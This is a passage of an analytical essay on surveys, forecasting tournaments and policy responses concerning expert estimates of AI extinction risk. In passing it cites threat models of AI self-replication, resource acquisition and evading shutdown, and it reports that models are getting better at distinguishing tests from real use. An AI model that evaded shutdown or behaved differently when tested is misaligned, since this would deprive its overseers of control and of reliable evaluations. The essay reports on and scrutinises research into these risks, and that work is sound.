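Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to ask how much reply rates would have to differ between people who agree and people who disagree. Let *p* be the true share who agree, and suppose they are *r* times as likely to reply as those who disagree. The share of agreement among the replies is then *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*). If people who agreed were twice as likely to reply, a result of 77 percent would imply a true share of about 63 percent. For the true share to be only half, they would have to be more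 than three times as likely to reply. That seems unlikely, though less so when the survey is about AI safety and comes from someone on a safety fellowship.

AI Impacts took more care to get a representative sample. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and paid people to take part. Fifteen percent responded. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers are probably over-represented, but only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had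 studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their under-representation would tend to lower the survey's overall estimate.

Seniority is harder to correct for. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who ignored the invitation said she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to have a say. Another computer scientist, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

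### Asking for a probability and asking for a worry

AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents get a version limited to the next 100 years, and others get one limited to humans failing to control AI. AI Impacts also asks about "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction as an example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

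The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists earlier samples of 352 in 2016 and 738 in 2022. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

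The doubling of the median overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to give round numbers like 5 and 10, so a median can stay at 5 for years and then jump to 10 when a few more people give higher answers. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent, so the two samples may differ for reasons unrelated to changing opinions. Staff of the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds people to survey. AI also changes quickly, and the answers were already more than 18 months old when they were published.

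These estimates are also sensitive to wording. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and researchers gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2042. When it asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap comes largely from how people read the question.

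Estimates of extinction risk may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In one experiment, forecasting researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts replied that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair point about the answers of 5%, but it doesn't show which format better reflects what people believe.

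O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

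In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a public account of the survey, team member Karanam answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that conclusion, because its question allowed only one answer, which shows each respondent's main worry but very little about the size of their other worries. If 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and regarded a flood of fake news as certain, every one of them might name misinformation as their main worry, and existential risk would score zero.

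The count also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Adding them all together gives as much as 12 percent, although the true total would be lower because some answers fell under more than one heading. On that count, worries about advanced AI would be about as common as worries about malicious use. But it would be just as reasonable to combine malicious use with misuse, which would put advanced AI well behind again.

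Still, the UCL survey found that few researchers think of extinction first when nobody has brought it up, which a list of probabilities can't show. It also found that 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1 percent of those who did not. Those who did not think AGI inevitable were far more likely to complain of hype.

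Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but also fear it could lead to disaster. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of researchers thought very advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them also gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The news site Cybernews found a similar mix of views in an October 2026 poll of 103 published AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. Yet 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

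Two reports, apparently of the same poll, gave different headline figures. Playtech reported that almost 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both can be true, since the second figure combines two answers. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

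### How recruitment shapes the answer

Several groups have answered much the same question about extinction or disempowerment. The figures for the Harvard audience come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and reflect answers given before the event.

| Group | How they came to answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Email to published authors | 5% | 16.2% |
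| AI researchers, December 2024 | Email to published authors | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Invitation to a summit on existential risk | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Chose to attend | about 50% | 50.5% |

Self-selection is probably the main reason the Harvard audience's median was about ten times that of the researchers in 2023. Other differences may also have contributed, since the event came more than two years later, the organisers altered the question slightly, and the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number.

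The safety leaders were 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and agreed to make their answers public. Their estimates of the risk before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so even the lowest matched the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023. This is unsurprising, since few people choose to work on preventing something they consider impossible. The leaders also disagreed about what the question meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

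The leaders leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but 73 percent wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power. When asked which kinds of work most needed more money, they favoured advocacy, policy and pressure on companies, and only 15 percent chose technical safety research. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had given them memos arguing for more attention to human takeovers before polling them. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had decided which memos got the most prominence. The answers are best read as the views of one influential circle within AI safety.

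The largest recent study of specialists is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in several ways and surveyed them in the autumn of 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

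To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found through a database or colleagues' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents must have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, so their response rate can't be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

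The panel considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical, affordable precautions, that estimate fell to 12 percent, and five risks stayed above 10 percent.

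The similarity between these numbers and the 10 percent from AI Impacts doesn't show that the experts agree, because they were answering very different questions. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. A very expensive wave of fraud could therefore qualify without causing human extinction. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after finding that some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

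The experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Someone who studies AI and weapons probably finds that subject more alarming than a colleague who studies privacy would. The order changed when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list: excessive reliance on AI came eighth, though it had ranked twentieth for severity in the specialists' ratings.

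Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge the drawback that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

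## Forecasting exercises in which experts argued with each other

Surveys don't show whether specialists would change their minds after a long argument with someone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to make predictions more accurate, tested this in 2022 and again in 2023. It gave specialists and superforecasters rewards or wages to debate AI risk for weeks or months, and their estimates were still far apart at the end.

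### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers and people who worked on biology or on existential risk in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them argue again, and asked everyone for a new individual forecast.

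The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately, so everyone had a reason to share their best arguments. Accuracy is difficult to reward on questions about 2100, because nobody can check the answers in time to pay the forecasters. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which some of the organisers wrote shortly before the tournament, recommends reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This discourages careless answers, but it rewards people for knowing their colleagues' opinions, which may be wrong.

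Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 12 percent among experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear and biological dangers, but the gap was widest for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

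Critics blamed the quality of the debate. One participant said comments and messages became less frequent over the months. Another had spent so much time among people worried about AI that he had mostly forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed.

By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what AI achieved on three benchmark tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a 9.7 percent chance, and experts 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance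 and experts 8.6 percent.

This counts in the experts' favour, but less than it seems to, because they also expected too much change elsewhere. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. People who did well on those questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly, so the scores so far are little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

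### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller exercise in response to the complaints about the debate. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

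Participants received hourly pay. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on advanced AI, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for evidence that might change those views.

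Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to estimate the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 170 times at the end. The institute had picked people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how far experts in general disagree. The small movement is more informative, and the debate caused little of it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out and politicians had begun to talk about AI risk, and three of the six gave the response of governments and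 the public as a reason for lowering theirs. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent.

One of the remaining three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and the third gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error.

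Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and their versions of the opposing case mostly matched what their opponents had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made that argument, so the omission may not matter much.

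Both groups saw about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that robots and the adoption of new technology would lag behind, that killing every human would be very difficult, and that AI had no particular reason to develop goals that required it.

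When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of that agreement comes from the broader question. Still, "sceptic" is a slightly misleading label for a group whose median was 30 percent, and one member wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

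Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the dispute to assumptions that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. Participants looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The answer to a good crux must also be uncertain, so an event that would sharply raise everyone's estimate is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen.

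Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. Her estimate if it doesn't, *x*, follows from the other numbers, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20 percent:

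0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, so *x* = 15.7%

Alice's estimate will therefore rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3. The average size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points. The rise and fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. If Alice expected on balance to be more worried in 2030, she should already be more worried.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked cruxes on a logarithmic scale, where a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. If *p* is the estimate before an answer and *q* is the estimate after it, the answer's value is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The average value of Alice's two answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.0045 with base-10 logarithms. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux gives her about 2 percent of what she could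 learn. That is close to the value of the concerned group's best cruxes.

The crux most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the numbers for a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they called Blake and Yael:

| | Now | If yes | If no |
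|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that METR would find these abilities at 15 percent and Yael put it at 31.5 percent, which the method combines into about 22 percent. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied a 5.35 percent reduction from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points.) Blake and Yael would end up further apart if METR found these abilities, and would move closer only if it didn't, because Yael would then worry less.

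Blake's forecast was unusually hard to change. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent after such a finding, but thought the finding had only a 1 percent chance of occurring.

Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which would lower the concerned group's median from 25 to 6 percent. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if those researchers halved theirs. Faster American economic growth, a common topic in public arguments about AI, would not change the median estimate in either group.

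### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public for forecasts. The experts include computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists. They explain their forecasts in writing but don't debate them with each other. The institute plans to continue the panel until 2028, which will let it check many of the forecasts.

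A question in the first wave that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 caused a dispute. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it could outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance and the rapid one 23 percent.

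A forum post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario required a lot of progress. Without an option for stagnation, respondents might take that scenario as the least they could reasonably expect. One of the researchers behind the panel replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level. The choice of scenarios could still have affected the answers. Giving some respondents a version with a less demanding slowest scenario would test this.

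The post also objected that the numbers weren't probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to what had happened. Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent sure of slow progress and expects the whole panel to agree afterwards about what happened. The most likely share of votes for "slow" is then 100 percent, but the average share, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, is 70 percent. A forecaster's answer is a probability only if they report the average and can rule out a split in the panel.

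The institute accepted the criticism of how it presented the results and had changed its wording by early December. It now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Quoting the result as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress repeats the mistake.

AI has continued to outpace forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the earlier leading models had already solved three between them.

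*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, after earlier waves on subjects such as robotics and AI timelines. The institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median answers were 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this smaller kind of disaster, and both groups were much more pessimistic than the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

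For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' forecasts depended heavily on the speed of progress up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are no higher than the 12 percent that AI experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, although AI had advanced faster than most of them expected. The comparison doesn't show whether experts became less worried as AI improved, because the 2026 panel drew on more professions and its estimates are conditional on a scenario. To measure a change of opinion, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question again.

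### Stubbornness or different starting points

Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement in the tournament puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, since no one would expect a forecast made in 2022 to embarrass them in 2100. The researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration gave weight to their peers' opinions, which also fits this explanation.

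Motives may also differ. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have a reason to want to be right, because they would then be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters, the commenter said, would lose little by raising their risk estimates from 0.1 to 2 percent. The commenter took the fact that they didn't as strong evidence that the arguments for high risk are weak.

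But people can also respond properly to evidence and still not converge. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they all know each other's estimates and know that everyone else knows them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption that they start from the same beliefs is problematic.

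Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1 percent. The second person's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77 percent. The gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76, even though neither was stubborn and both gave the evidence the same weight.

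The second explanation seems to fit the sceptics better. They named evidence that would raise their estimates tenfold, and eight weeks of conversation could not supply it. This explanation would be more convincing if they had already revised their estimates in response to evidence they had named in advance, but most of the crux questions won't have answers until 2030.

The concerned group is harder to judge. Its members put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and another commenter asked whether they reason this way about most subjects or only about AI. If they do so only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. A third person replied that anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory. The exercise covered only AI, so it can't show how either group reasons about other subjects.

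Small changes of mind are also common when scholars collaborate with their opponents on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the responses reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The organisers chose the institute's sceptics and concerned participants for holding firm views and defending them well, so both groups were among the people least likely to be persuaded. An engineer or legislator who has never thought about AI risk might respond quite differently to the same arguments.

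## The 2023 extinction statement and the reports and advisers that followed it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a warning that takes about ten seconds to read, so it could reach busy officials who are unlikely to spend eight weeks arguing about AI risk. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

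Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors at Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

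The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They wrote in a preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would "open up discussion" (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

The statement's brevity also let people who agreed on little else sign it. It gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. The median AI researcher that year put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 percent, and someone with that view could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 percent. The list of signatories leaves out everyone who declined to sign or never heard of the statement, so it can't show what share of the field agreed.

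### How governments used the statement

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, retweeted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. A week later the UK Government announced in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that it would host a summit on AI safety, and noted that dozens of experts had just compared AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

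Sunak (2023) also quoted the whole sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to act. He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of the science. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the worst outcome and that some experts thought it would never happen.

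A quotation in a speech shows that a text reached a speechwriter, but not that it changed a decision. Sunak's speech is better evidence of influence than most, because he gave the developers' warnings as a reason for what he was announcing. In giving that reason, he spoke mainly about who was worried and said little about how people might lose control of AI.

But politicians choose reasons that will sound good, and Sunak was already moving in this direction before the statement came out. On 24 May, six days before its release, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The government had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that Sunak also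 invited the three executives to the summit at the meeting, and that they agreed to give his government early access to their models. If that is right, he was planning the summit before the public saw the statement.

In TIME's account, two people with knowledge of the meeting said Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center did not publish that declaration until six days after the meeting. He may have seen an advance copy, since the Center must have gathered the first signatures before publication. In that case the statement could have influenced him earlier than the public record suggests. Or the two people may have combined separate conversations, which would make the rest of the account less reliable too.

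Sunak's alarm may have begun before the extinction statement. Dragos Tudorache, who was leading work on the EU's AI law in the European Parliament, thought it began with an open letter in March 2023 from Elon Musk and about 1,000 others, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). That same month, Sunak's government published a policy paper on AI that mentioned existential risk only in passing.

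Officials in Washington and Brussels had access to the same statement, so their responses offer a rough comparison. Two days before the summit, the White House issued an order on AI that concentrated on bias, lost jobs and national security. The EU was finishing a law it had been working on for about five years. Only Britain built an event around extreme risks. Joe White, its technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose the subject to avoid repeating work by the G7 and others. Critics thought Sunak wanted to attract AI companies, and pointed out that he had promised not to "rush to regulate". Since the three governments responded so differently, the statement probably mattered most where a government already wanted to act and could use it as a justification.

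TIME reported that 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed a declaration on AI at the November summit at Bletchley Park. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* also lists a deal to vet companies' models before release and an agreement to convene the expert panel.

The AI Safety Institute was the most concrete result. TIME reported that the government first asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies ruled this out, so officials settled for testing models through a chat interface, and the companies agreed not to keep logs. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. It often did not publish its findings or say whether the companies had acted on them, so outsiders could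 not tell whether the tests had made any model safer.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the panel that Sunak proposed, which now produces the *International AI Safety Report*. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the report. The British testing body, since renamed the AI Security Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

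More than 100 experts contribute, but a team of just over 30 writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The combined draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The writers consider all the comments and decide which to accept.

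Bengio's team has full discretion over what it writes, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility, so governments can comment on the text but can't veto it. At the IPCC, which Sunak took as his model, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the conclusions but also a chance to weaken them. Because governments don't approve the text from Bengio's team, none has committed itself to the findings.

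The contributors disagree about a great deal. The senior advisers include Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of forecasts of AI catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, another senior adviser, doubted that most respondents to the AI Impacts survey had analysed the risk carefully. The writers describe where specialists differ, for instance over how many jobs AI will eliminate, and what evidence is missing, rather than trying to settle such differences with a single probability. They also present four OECD scenarios for the years up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

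This approach makes it easier for people with opposing views to work on the same document, but it gives less help to an official who wants to know which side is right. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, which both a sceptic and a worried reader could quote.

The 2026 edition is meant to help officials with the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Officials who act too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Even figures that were accurate when published can be out of date within a year. Between the two editions, the longest programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from ones that take a person under ten minutes to ones that take about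 half an hour.

A simple example shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. With these invented costs, an official who accepted the expert estimate should act, and one who accepted the superforecaster estimate should wait. New evidence would change the decision only if it arrived in time and moved an official's estimate across the 2 percent threshold. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so officials have to estimate the costs themselves.

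One partial solution is an "if-then" commitment, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned in his foreword. A company or government decides in advance what it will do if a test finds a particular dangerous ability, so it doesn't have to act before there is evidence. This depends on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. In 2025 several companies acted on incomplete evidence instead, releasing new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

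It is harder to show that policymakers use the report. In his own foreword, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it an essential tool for policymakers. But Britain helps to run the report, and India was about to host the summit that would showcase it, so both ministers had reasons to praise it. The nominations from more than 30 countries and organisations show attention and some willingness to take part. Stronger evidence would be a law that relied on the report's findings, or an official who could name a decision that it changed.

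The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They expect a separate United Nations panel to help cover the rest. In Washington, the same choice of priorities had already caused a dispute over who was advising Congress.

### Fellows and funded advisers in Washington

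An official has to find time to read a report, but an adviser in the same office can answer a question that afternoon. Haas thought experts gain lasting influence when they take posts inside government. Private donors have paid for some such posts in Washington.

In October 2023 the news site Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which described more than a dozen such advisers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed them as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded the eight-week debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters, paid their salaries. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require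 companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

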